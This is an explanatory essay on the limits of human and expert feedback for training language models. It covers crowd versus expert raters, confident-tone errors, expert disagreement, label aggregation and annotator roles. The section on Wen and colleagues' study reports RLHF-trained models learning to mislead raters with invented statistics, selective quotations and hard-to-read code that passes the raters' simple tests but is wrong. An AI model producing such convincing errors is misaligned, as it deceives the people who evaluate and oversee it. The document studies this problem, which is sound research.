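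For translations from Chinese, the crowd rated a machine system above both human translations, while the professionals ranked it seventh. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because each crowd average comes from about 2,000 ratings, enough for random errors to largely cancel out. A general tendency to give high marks would not explain it either, since it would raise all ten scores alike. The workers seem to have missed the same differences between translations. Among the German translations, the crowd did rank the two ordinary human ones first, but its ten averages spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

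Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing German translation as much as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check against the original. If so, the crowdworkers relied on closeness to the source's wording as a surface cue that the professionals did not need.

Knowing both languages was not enough by itself. The competition's official German ratings came from a mix of researchers and translators, who placed the paraphrase last and ranked two machine systems above one of the ordinary human translations. They rated fewer than half of the test segments, and different ones for different systems, so the setup may partly explain these rankings.

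Freitag and colleagues got the clearest results when they also changed the form of the feedback. A second group of professional translators highlighted and classified every error they found, up to five per segment, so they could not mark a sentence down merely because it was unusual. Most major errors counted for five points and most minor ones for one. The best machine system for German averaged 2.02 error points per segment, compared with 0.75 and 0.91 for the two ordinary human translations.

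These systems are from 2020, so the ranking doesn't show how good machine translation is today, but the way the crowd's judgements failed is still relevant. Freitag and colleagues note that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal while machine translation is poor, but that this signal may disappear as quality improves. Any reader can see the errors that weak systems make, but once developers have removed those, only a translator notices the errors that remain.

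### Wrong answers in the right format

On GPQA's four-option science questions, experts scored 65% and skilled people from other fields scored 34%. Guessing would score 25%, so the non-experts covered only 12% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and the experts 53%. Whether asking more non-experts would have helped depends on how their errors were distributed. The most common answer in a large crowd would be right if the 66% who were wrong on a question split evenly among the three wrong answers, at 22% each, but it would be wrong if 40% chose the same plausible wrong answer.

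The most widely used part of GPQA cannot show which of these is typical. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that this 198-question subset includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection guaranteed that the non-experts would do badly on the subset, whatever the pattern of their errors on other questions.

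GPQA also tests answering, whereas raters usually judge answers that someone else has written. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge answers. They trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT, then showed about 70 Mechanical Turk workers an imitation model's answer alongside ChatGPT's without revealing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's answers or better. But the same training brought little or no improvement on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell.

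Gudibande and colleagues compare two answers to a question about two reinforcement learning methods. ChatGPT's answer opens with an overview, lists the differences and ends with a summary. The answer from a model trained to imitate ChatGPT has the same structure and sounds equally confident, but its explanation is completely wrong. They suggest that crowdworkers who lack subject knowledge or spend little time on an answer may miss such errors.

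This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask domain experts to judge the same pairs. The workers saw 255 general prompts, from which the researchers had removed coding questions because crowdworkers could not review them reliably. On many of the remaining prompts, a well-organised answer may have been about as good as ChatGPT's, even though the model that wrote it would have failed a factual test. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge instead, its ratings followed the same trends as the workers', although it had far more knowledge than the models it was judging. Subject knowledge may therefore not help much unless the judge uses it to check each claim.

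### How a confident tone hides errors

A surface cue can even be a sensible way to check accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 judgements of summaries, it learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

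Checking whether a summary's sentences match the article's is a reasonable test of accuracy, since a copied sentence is unlikely to misreport the article. But it doesn't measure whether the model can condense a text in its own words. Labellers did not significantly prefer the model's summaries to a copy of the article's first three sentences. This would not have changed if labellers had known more about the subject, though an instruction about copying might have helped.

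A confident tone is a worse guide to correctness. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

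| Requested tone | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error counts put the three kinds of text in the reverse order of the researchers' counts. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive texts, which had the most. By these estimates, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious texts, about a fifth in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones.

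Several workers had marked each text, and Hosking and colleagues used the most common judgement. When an error is hard to see, this kind of vote is less likely to catch it than a single worker is. If each worker notices a given error 30% of the time, a majority of five will notice it only 16% of the time, even when their judgements are independent. A developer could instead reject a text if any of the five objects, which would catch 83% of such errors. But if each worker also wrongly objects to 5% of correct texts, this rule would reject 23% of correct texts.

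The workers were paying attention. In a related experiment with the same recruitment and checks, they gave a deliberately mismatched text the lower score over 97% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors in that experiment was 0.64, which the researchers considered good. Labellers can evidently pay attention and agree with one another but still overlook most of the errors.

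The comparison does not isolate the effect of subject knowledge. The three researchers were not experts on the topics of the texts, but they knew what the experiment was about and took more time than the workers. The workers' pay covered less than three minutes for a typical pair of texts, and in that time they had to look for seven kinds of error and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Anyone who spent twenty minutes on a how-to guide might have found what the researchers found.

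### When a model learns what raters overlook

The texts in that experiment sounded confident because someone had asked for that tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces convincing errors without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

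The researchers trained each model with RLHF and had people judge its output before and after. For the passages, they hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python, and gave them ten minutes to read the code, write tests and run them. They paid both groups more for correct judgements.

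| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Passages, votes by chatbot users | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

After RLHF, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more often correct. With the first reward, each reader's accuracy fell from 57% to 42%, which is worse than chance. A majority vote of five independent readers would have been right 63% of the time before training but only 34% after, because adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time.

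The wrong arguments had become more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which readers noticed easily. The trained model's arguments supported the same answer throughout, using invented statistics or selected quotations. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. The students therefore relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, a program failed almost three quarters of the full set of tests but passed every test the student had written.

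The reward for programs probably encouraged this directly. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, after a pilot study showed that people check code in much the same way. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people. The result for code therefore depends on how well the tests represent a human rater, whereas both rewards for the passages came from human judgements.

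The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the results would differ with today's models. Current models make fewer mistakes, so raters would have fewer wrong answers to accept. But the remaining mistakes are probably harder to find, for the reason Freitag and colleagues gave about translation.

The readers needed no academic knowledge beyond the passage, but a passage of that length takes about fifteen minutes to read and they had three. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so more time might have helped these readers as much as a specialist would. The programming students did have relevant knowledge, but the trained model still raised their error rate. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so it is unclear whether professional software engineers would have made fewer errors in the same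 ten minutes.

### Do domain experts resist the same cues?

A rater can be accurate and still be swayed by a confident tone. Suppose a general rater accepts 40% of wrong answers in plain language and 50% of the same answers in a confident tone, while a physician accepts 10% and 20%. The physician is far more accurate, but the confident tone makes both raters accept ten percentage points more of the wrong answers. A good test would show domain experts and general raters the same errors in both versions and compare how much their judgements change.

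The translation study comes closest to testing this, because both groups saw the same texts, including one that was correct but unusual. Professionals ranked that text above every machine system's output and the crowd did not, which suggests that the professionals relied less on literal wording. Hosking and colleagues show that careful checking finds errors in confident answers that hurried crowdworkers miss, but not that domain experts resist the confident tone when they are equally hurried. The crowdworkers in that study also preferred longer answers, until they became repetitive, but the researchers did not test whether domain experts do the same.

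Neither study tested flattery, and subject knowledge may protect people least against it. A physician who knows the right dose will reject a wrong one, however politely the model states it. But if she gives her opinion on a question the evidence doesn't settle and the model agrees, she has no fact to correct the answer with. Someone with strong professional opinions may even give a model more to agree with than a general rater would.

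Experts also have to apply their knowledge, which can take time. A specialist can recognise some false claims at once, and this is probably her greatest advantage over a general rater with a search engine. But she has to work through the steps of a long solution or a hard-to-read program like anyone else, and if she skims, she relies on the same surface cues as a general rater.

### From better labels to a better reward model

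A reward model can learn to rely on surface cues even when the people who labeled its training data did not. As in the warfarin example, it may learn from a physician's choices to favor longer answers unless the data include pairs in which the shorter answer is correct. Physicians can label such pairs reliably, but general raters may choose the longer answer, which would train the model to favor length.

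None of the studies described here tested this directly, by training one reward model on domain experts' labels and another on general raters' labels for the same pairs. Snow and colleagues' emotion experiment compared the two kinds of label, but only for training a simple classifier that nobody then used as a target for further training.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passages. One learned from people who had been told to do their best without a time limit, and the other learned from votes by anonymous chatbot users. Training a language model with either one raised the share of its wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points. More careful labels do not seem to have protected people from this, though the evidence is indirect, since the two reward models differed in other ways and neither used domain experts.

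The other clue, by contrast, is that when the researchers rewarded the models for matching the answer key, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward were therefore a large part of the problem. Expert labels should help to the extent that they come closer to an answer key, and for many questions in medicine or law they are the only way to get close to one.

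### Critiques written by a model

Developers can also help raters find errors by having a language model write a critique of each answer. The rater then reads a specific objection, such as "this program fails when the list is empty", and only has to check whether it is true. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that a model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

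False alarms matter more when fewer answers are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If 40 programs out of 100 are faulty, it flags 32 of them and 12 sound programs, so nearly three quarters of its flags are right. If only five are faulty, it flags four of them and 19 sound programs. A rater who always followed the critic would then judge 80 programs correctly, while one who ignored it and accepted every program would judge 95 correctly. As models improve, raters therefore need critics that raise fewer false alarms.

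The wording of the task can considerably change how many comments a model flags. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single overall question about the TikTok comments, it labelled 30.2% of them hostile to immigrants. With the two separate questions, it labelled 21.8%, about 2,200 fewer comments. They found that the versions that flagged more comments tended to flag those about border control and economic competition.

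A general rater can check the objection about the empty list by running the program, but needs a reliable source or a physician to check a critic's claim that an answer overlooks an interaction between two drugs. Critiques therefore save the most time for people who already know enough to dismiss a false one. They also don't remove the incentive that Wen and colleagues studied. If developers train a critic on whether raters find its objections persuasive, it may learn to raise convincing objections to correct answers.

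Such aids also include generated test cases and debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on them had not tested them on errors that mislead people, and name Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A critic that finds obvious bugs saves a software engineer some time, but it improves her labels only if it finds errors she would have accepted.

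## Disagreement and shifting criteria among experts

Many of the judgements that developers buy from specialists can't be checked against a known correct answer. Two psychiatrists can agree on every fact in a chatbot's reply to a distressed user and still score the reply differently, and one of them may give it a different score next month. These inconsistencies have three main causes, which require different remedies.

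A slip is a judgement that the labeller would correct on a second look, as when a tired physician misreads a dose. A category shifts when the labeller changes where its boundary lies. A physician may accept "talk to your doctor" as a safety warning in the morning, then require warnings to name a specific danger after reading the same phrase fifty times. Labellers differ in principle when each judges consistently but by a different standard. One physician thinks a chatbot should never discuss doses, and a colleague thinks that refusing does more harm.

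Comparing two raters' labels once cannot separate these causes of disagreement. Asking the same person to judge the same item again, without a reminder of the earlier label, helps distinguish them.

| Cause | Same person, same item, weeks later | Effect of adding similar raters |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Some labels change, about equally in both directions | Errors largely cancel out |
| Shifting category | Labels change mostly in one direction | Mixes old and new standards |
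| Difference of principle | Labels mostly stay the same | Makes the average more stable, but people still disagree |

### Machine-learning experts who changed their minds

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category shifts as they label data. In one of its examples, a person labelling web pages about travel may never have considered whether an airline's page for investors counts until one turns up. Either decision may conflict with some of their earlier labels, in which case the program learns from both standards.

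To measure how often people change their labels, the researchers had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Amershi, 2016), reports that the experts gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time on average, which means each expert changed the label on about 37 pages. These experts knew how learning systems respond to data, and presumably knew that inconsistent labels do harm, but they still labeled inconsistently.

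Six of the nine people's labels changed significantly on a test of symmetry. When there are only two labels, this test compares the number of pages that went from "yes" to "no" with the number that went the other way. Slips could explain 37 changes that split into 19 and 18, but a split of 30 and 7 would suggest that the person had become stricter or more lenient. A steady rate of slips is therefore a poor explanation for the changes in those six people's labels. The test cannot show whether their standards moved during labelling or in the four weeks in between, and the other three may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out.

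*Consistency is Key* (2023) found a similar instability in four language tasks, where annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. It also reviewed research in the field and found that researchers rarely report how well labellers agree with themselves. Without that figure, agreement between labellers is hard to interpret. If two people share the same standard for a yes-or-no label, but each mislabels 15% of items at random, they will agree with each other on about 75% of items, and each will agree with their own earlier labels at about the same rate. A developer who measures only the agreement between them might conclude that they apply different standards.

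### Letting a category change in the open

Concept evolution is hard to handle in an ordinary labelling tool, where people simply sort each item into "cat" or "not cat". Structured labelling lets them create named groups within each category, such as "lions" or "cat posters". If they later decide that posters don't count as cats, they can move the whole group instead of searching for every poster they have labelled. They can also merge and split groups. An assisted version suggests a group for each new item and shows similar items that the person has already placed.

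Kulesza and colleagues tested structured labelling in five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study. Amershi reports that people preferred it to an ordinary tool, and that they revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently when using it. Their revisions were therefore not all signs of carelessness.

Consistency was the right aim because the labellers were defining their own category. But a specialist contractor could use groups to apply her own idea of a "safety warning" consistently, and that idea could still differ from the developer's. The developer could at least see the difference from the groups, where the contractor had put all the stock warnings under "inadequate".

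*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended this approach to groups of crowdworkers. Complete labelling instructions are difficult to write even for categories that seem simple, and workers fill the gaps in different ways. Screening workers does not help with this, and it can lead a company to reject honest workers who read an unclear instruction differently. Revolt treated disagreement as a sign that the category was unclear. Workers first labelled items separately, then explained their labels where they disagreed and sorted the disputed items into groups. The person who had ordered the data could then decide how to label each group. This cost more than ordinary labelling, but it let that person redraw the category later without collecting new labels.

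The crowdworkers only had to show that it was unclear whether a cat poster should count as a cat. Someone who knew the goal could then decide. The method works less well when nobody has the authority to decide, or when several people with equal authority would decide differently.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists then judged all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 evaluations.

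Each evaluation consisted of eight scores from 1 to 5, two for potential harm and six for quality. The quality factors included empathy, correctness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer marks the limits of what a chatbot can do. The psychiatrists worked from written descriptions of every score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing the differences.

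| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Average of all three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | -0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | -0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | -0.001 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | -0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Active listening had the highest agreement of the eight factors, but its single-rater coefficient was still below 0.40, which researchers usually treat as the minimum. The overall coefficient was 0.269, so real differences between the answers account for only about 27% of the variance in the scores, perhaps partly because the four models wrote fairly similar answers.

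Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement beyond chance:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance)

For boundaries, the alpha of -0.203 means that the psychiatrists disagreed about 20% more than if all their scores had been reassigned at random. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. A steady difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, so the psychiatrists need not have ranked the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 2, another a 3 and another a 4, alpha would be about -0.5, even though none of them ranked any answer above another.

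One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Careless errors are very unlikely to have produced such a regular pattern. Subtracting each rater's average would remove the difference in strictness, but C's adjusted scores would still be nearly identical for most answers, so they would be of little use for judging which answer was better.

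The interviews linked the other differences to how each psychiatrist approached the work. A looked first at whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that could not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so failed answers that were safe but cold. C looked at whether an answer would suit people from different cultures and whether it allowed for how little a chatbot knows about its user. All three are recognisable positions within psychiatry.

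This explanation is convincing for boundaries, where the stated rules match the scores, but less certain for the other factors. The researchers held the interviews after the scoring and searched them for explanations of patterns they had already found. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so they could not separate the effect of an approach from that of a strict or lenient temperament. They acknowledge that opinions about whether AI should offer mental health support at all influenced the scoring. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so it is unknown how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

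The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm scales. The description of the method makes 5 the best score on every factor, but the results treat a high harm score as a sign of more harm and conclude that C saw the answers as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. C averaged above 4.7 on these scales, and the gaps between raters were small enough that the others must have averaged about 4 or higher. If high scores meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have found the typical answer seriously harmful, including A, who passed most answers that avoided harm. It seems more likely that 5 meant safe, in which case C considered the answers less harmful than the other two did and was not strict about everything.

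### Where the psychiatrists differed most

Jafari and colleagues describe answers about suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although their figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations was marginally higher. They measured disagreement as the average distance of an answer's three scores from their mean. This was 0.602 for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for answers that might punish behaviour related to ADHD.

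The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on ADHD. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.022) but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Disagreement on a typical ADHD answer was about 0.44, the value when two psychiatrists rate an answer 4 and the third rates it 3. The greater disagreement about suicide still matters to developers, who might expect experts to agree most where the stakes are highest.

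Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the answer. On boundaries, disagreement was 0.921 for GPT-5 but 0.758 for Grok-4, while on empathy the psychiatrists disagreed more about Grok-4's answers than about any other model's. A developer who measures agreement on one model's answers can't assume it will be the same for another's.

Giving specialists eight criteria to score also did not ensure that they judged each one separately. A severe harm can be unlikely, but the scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were nearly as closely correlated (0.901), while C's were almost uncorrelated (0.051).

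### Would a larger panel help?

Jafari and colleagues claim that larger pools of annotators cannot resolve such disagreement. If "resolve" means making psychiatrists agree, this is probably right. But a larger panel would make their average more reliable. The standard formula, for a panel of k raters, is:

reliability of the average = k × r/(1 + (k - 1) × r)

Here r is the coefficient for one rater. With r at 0.269 and three raters, the formula gives 0.525, as in the table. Nine raters would reach 0.77, which counts as excellent under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use. For boundaries, passing 0.75 would take 32 raters. These figures assume that additional psychiatrists would vary in the same way as the first three, and three people are a weak basis for that assumption.

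A reliable average is not necessarily a good standard. If half of all psychiatrists would rate an answer 2 for boundaries and half would rate it 4, a huge panel's average would be close to 3, but its individual ratings would also reveal the two groups. With three raters, nobody can tell whether C's rule is common in the profession or peculiar to C. This matters because a developer should probably treat a view held by 40% of psychiatrists differently from one held by 2%. All three psychiatrists had also trained in the United States. The researchers call the study an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more panels.

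Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The psychiatrists saw one message and one answer, without a patient history or a chance to ask questions. B pointed out that raters had to imagine who was receiving the answer and might imagine different people. Two psychiatrists with identical principles could then give different scores because one pictured a teenager living alone and the other an adult who already had a therapist. Giving the raters a short description of the user would test this explanation. If their scores moved closer together, part of what looked like a difference in principle came from imagining different users.

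More information would not remove all disagreement among experts. In the field trials for the current American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which Jafari and colleagues cite, the clinicians had met the patients, but their agreement (kappa) still ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

Domain experts outside psychiatry also disagree. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that two graders agreed about 71% of the time. This is close to the 73% among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data, though the GDPval graders could also call a tie, which makes agreement by chance less likely. The graders' professional knowledge qualified them to judge harder work but did not bring them close to unanimity. Studies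 of search engines have found that trained assessors disagree about which documents are relevant, and that features of the document and topic predict where they disagree, so these disagreements are not just random slips.

### What happens when developers combine the labels

If one psychiatrist scores an answer 1 and another scores it 5, the average is 3, and a reward model trained on averages cannot distinguish this answer from one that both psychiatrists found mediocre. The difference would matter a great deal in most medical decisions, because the disputed answer might be dangerous.

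Averages can also hide how little one person's standard affects the ranking. C gave 332 answers a 2 for boundaries, which lowered their averages by the same amount and left their order unchanged. A and B alone therefore determined which of those answers a model trained on the averages would learn to prefer. C's rule could affect the ranking only through the remaining 28 answers.

Preference labels lose the disagreement in another way. Suppose 50 psychiatrists prefer an answer that opens with a reminder that it comes from an AI, and 50 prefer the same answer without the reminder. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, its average loss is 0.69. If it scores either one a point higher, the loss is 0.31 on half the labels and 1.31 on the other half, for an average of 0.81. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, just as it would if 100 people had seen no difference and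 guessed. Something unrelated, such as length, may then determine which kind of answer the language model learns to give.

A reward model can learn nothing from experts' rankings even when a clear majority prefers one answer in every pair. If three psychiatrists rank answers X, Y and Z in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. No set of scores can match all three of these majority preferences, so the reward model can do no better than score the answers equally. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

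Forced choices also hide cases in which people would accept several answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers each won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most judges had accepted.

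Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. The percentage alone doesn't show that, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had ticked 65% of the boxes at random, about 80% of questions would still have had at least two majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence, since some gave coherent local or practical grounds for a rejected answer. A reward model also doesn't discard the losing answer in a comparison, and may score it only slightly lower. But the study does show that a simple question about acceptability adds information, since it distinguishes two answers that most people accept from two that most people reject.

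### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Developers who try to avoid these problems by dropping people whose labels are unstable may change the majority verdict on some items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a dataset in which 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests.

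The removed annotators were more permissive. Annotators in the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than those in the more consistent half. Age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators. The analysis did not measure professional knowledge, so it does not show whether domain experts would have been more consistent.

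These annotators may not have been unreliable. The inconsistency measure compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly grouped requests. Someone who rated every privacy request at 90 would look very consistent, while someone who carefully distinguished harmless privacy requests from dangerous ones could look inconsistent, and would probably also have a lower average. Removing people who make this distinction would make the labels stricter without improving them.

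The size of the effect is also unclear. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators per request. The majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the annotators came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The counts suggest that some verdicts were so close that almost any change in the panel would have flipped them. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering leads to a better reward model.

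Repeated judgements in the same paper are easier to interpret. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. The ratings don't seem to reflect a principle, or even a shifting category. The person probably had no real opinion about a greeting and gave a number because the form required one.

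Annotators also rated pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 5% of people on a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% on a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% on a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two technical pairs had the most inconsistent ratings, perhaps because people without the subject knowledge could not tell that both versions asked for the same thing. A nuclear engineer might have given both versions of the reactor request the same rating. If so, subject knowledge would remove this kind of inconsistency, even though the psychiatrists, who had such knowledge, still disagreed over principles.

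### Clearer criteria, discussion and separate views

The easiest remedy is to write clearer anchors, the descriptions of what each score stands for. The psychiatrists already had detailed ones, but "boundaries" combined several questions. A developer could ask separately whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would presumably agree on both, much as the crowdworkers in Hakimi and colleagues' study agreed more once they answered two specific questions. The dispute would then be about how many points each feature is worth. Someone would still have to decide that, but they would do so deliberately instead of leaving it to how the psychiatrists happened to score.

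Discussion before a vote can raise agreement sharply, as it did among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. Jafari and colleagues argue that long discussions may produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that better calibration would not have brought their psychiatrists into agreement. One 90-minute session is not enough to establish the claim about calibration, and they concede among the study's limitations that further calibration might help. A reasonable compromise is to record everyone's scores before and after the discussion. This would help developers distinguish slips, as when a psychiatrist says "I missed that sentence", from differences that more training is unlikely to remove, as when a psychiatrist defends the original score.

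In adjudication, a senior person decides the disputed cases. This works well for careless errors, and for unclear categories if the adjudicator knows the goal. Jafari and colleagues argue that when experts disagree on principle, there may be no correct answer. One psychiatrist in their study said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The adjudicator's decision in such cases should not be called the truth, but a developer may still need one. Hospitals have policies on questions that divide their doctors, and a chatbot that follows a stated policy may be safer than one trained on an unplanned mixture of three policies.

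Developers can also keep the experts' views separate. Jafari and colleagues recommend jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues in which a model predicts how each annotator would label an item and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that experts state their approach before they begin, so that each score comes with the view behind it. The developer of a tool for a crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits a crisis, or have a person review answers on which the predicted votes are split.

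Separate views are worth keeping only if they are stable. To check this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that this would add about 5% to the labelling budget. This many repeats is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but too few to rank people by reliability. If a person gives the same label again on 16 of 20 items, the margin of error around that 80% is about 18 percentage points.

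Each expert must also label enough items for a model to learn their view, which is expensive at specialist rates. A general chatbot still has to send one answer to a user it has little information about. It cannot determine in advance whether that person is casually curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and Jafari and colleagues leave open how a model should detect the difference during a conversation and change its approach.

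## When experts and users want different things

Even if every psychiatrist agreed on the best reply to a distressed user, the user might prefer another one. Subject knowledge helps people judge whether an answer is true and what harm it could do, but it doesn't determine what someone else should want. Suppose a patient just diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, asks a chatbot to explain it in plain words. A cardiologist can check the explanation for accuracy, but can't tell from the medical facts how much detail the patient wants, or whether she would rather read the stroke statistics now or discuss them at her next appointment.

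### Three roles for the people who give feedback

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers give annotators (his term for feedback providers) three roles, usually without stating which one they intend.

In the first role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, annotators supply evidence about facts, or about what a community believes or prefers, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. In the third, annotators have the authority to decide. The designers follow their decision because of who the annotators are, even if the designers disagree and nobody can prove the decision correct.

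Coyne thinks a group can have this authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow its decisions. Such a group is a kind of small legislature. He does not think people gain the authority just by working as annotators. By his criteria, different people would fill each role in the case of the patient's request.

| Role | Question about the explanation | Who qualifies |
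|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Does it fit the developer's policy on health answers? | Anyone who reliably judges as the designers would, including a trained crowdworker |
| Evidence about facts | Is it correct, and does it leave out anything that affects the patient's safety? | A cardiologist |
| Evidence about preferences | Would most patients find it clear and considerate? | A representative group of patients, or someone who knows patients' views well, such as a nurse |
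| Authority | Should the chatbot mention the risk of death to patients who have not asked? | A representative group of the public whose decision the developer has agreed to follow |

The cardiologist's knowledge of the heart qualifies her only for the second row. The role also affects how a developer should interpret disagreement. If two cardiologists disagree about a fact, at least one is probably wrong, but two patients who disagree about whether an explanation is too blunt may both be reporting their reactions accurately. A developer who drops the unusual patient loses part of what the survey was meant to measure. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement rates or an answer key to check annotators who represent a population.

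Coyne places InstructGPT in the first role, because its developers were fitting it to their own preferences, and Anthropic's 2022 assistant in the second, because its crowdworkers applied their own standards. Many projects mix the roles. Labellers who are told only to make sure that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community. Coyne suggests that this confusion explains some of the low agreement among RLHF labellers, though he has not tested the idea. He also warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to physicians or the public while keeping the power to overrule them.

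The authority that Coyne describes belongs to groups, so it does not quite cover the patient, who represents nobody else. She still has the best claim to decide how much she reads about her own heart, but that claim applies only to her own conversation. If the developer also trains the model on her rating, the rating affects what other patients read, and for that purpose it is only one piece of evidence about what patients prefer.

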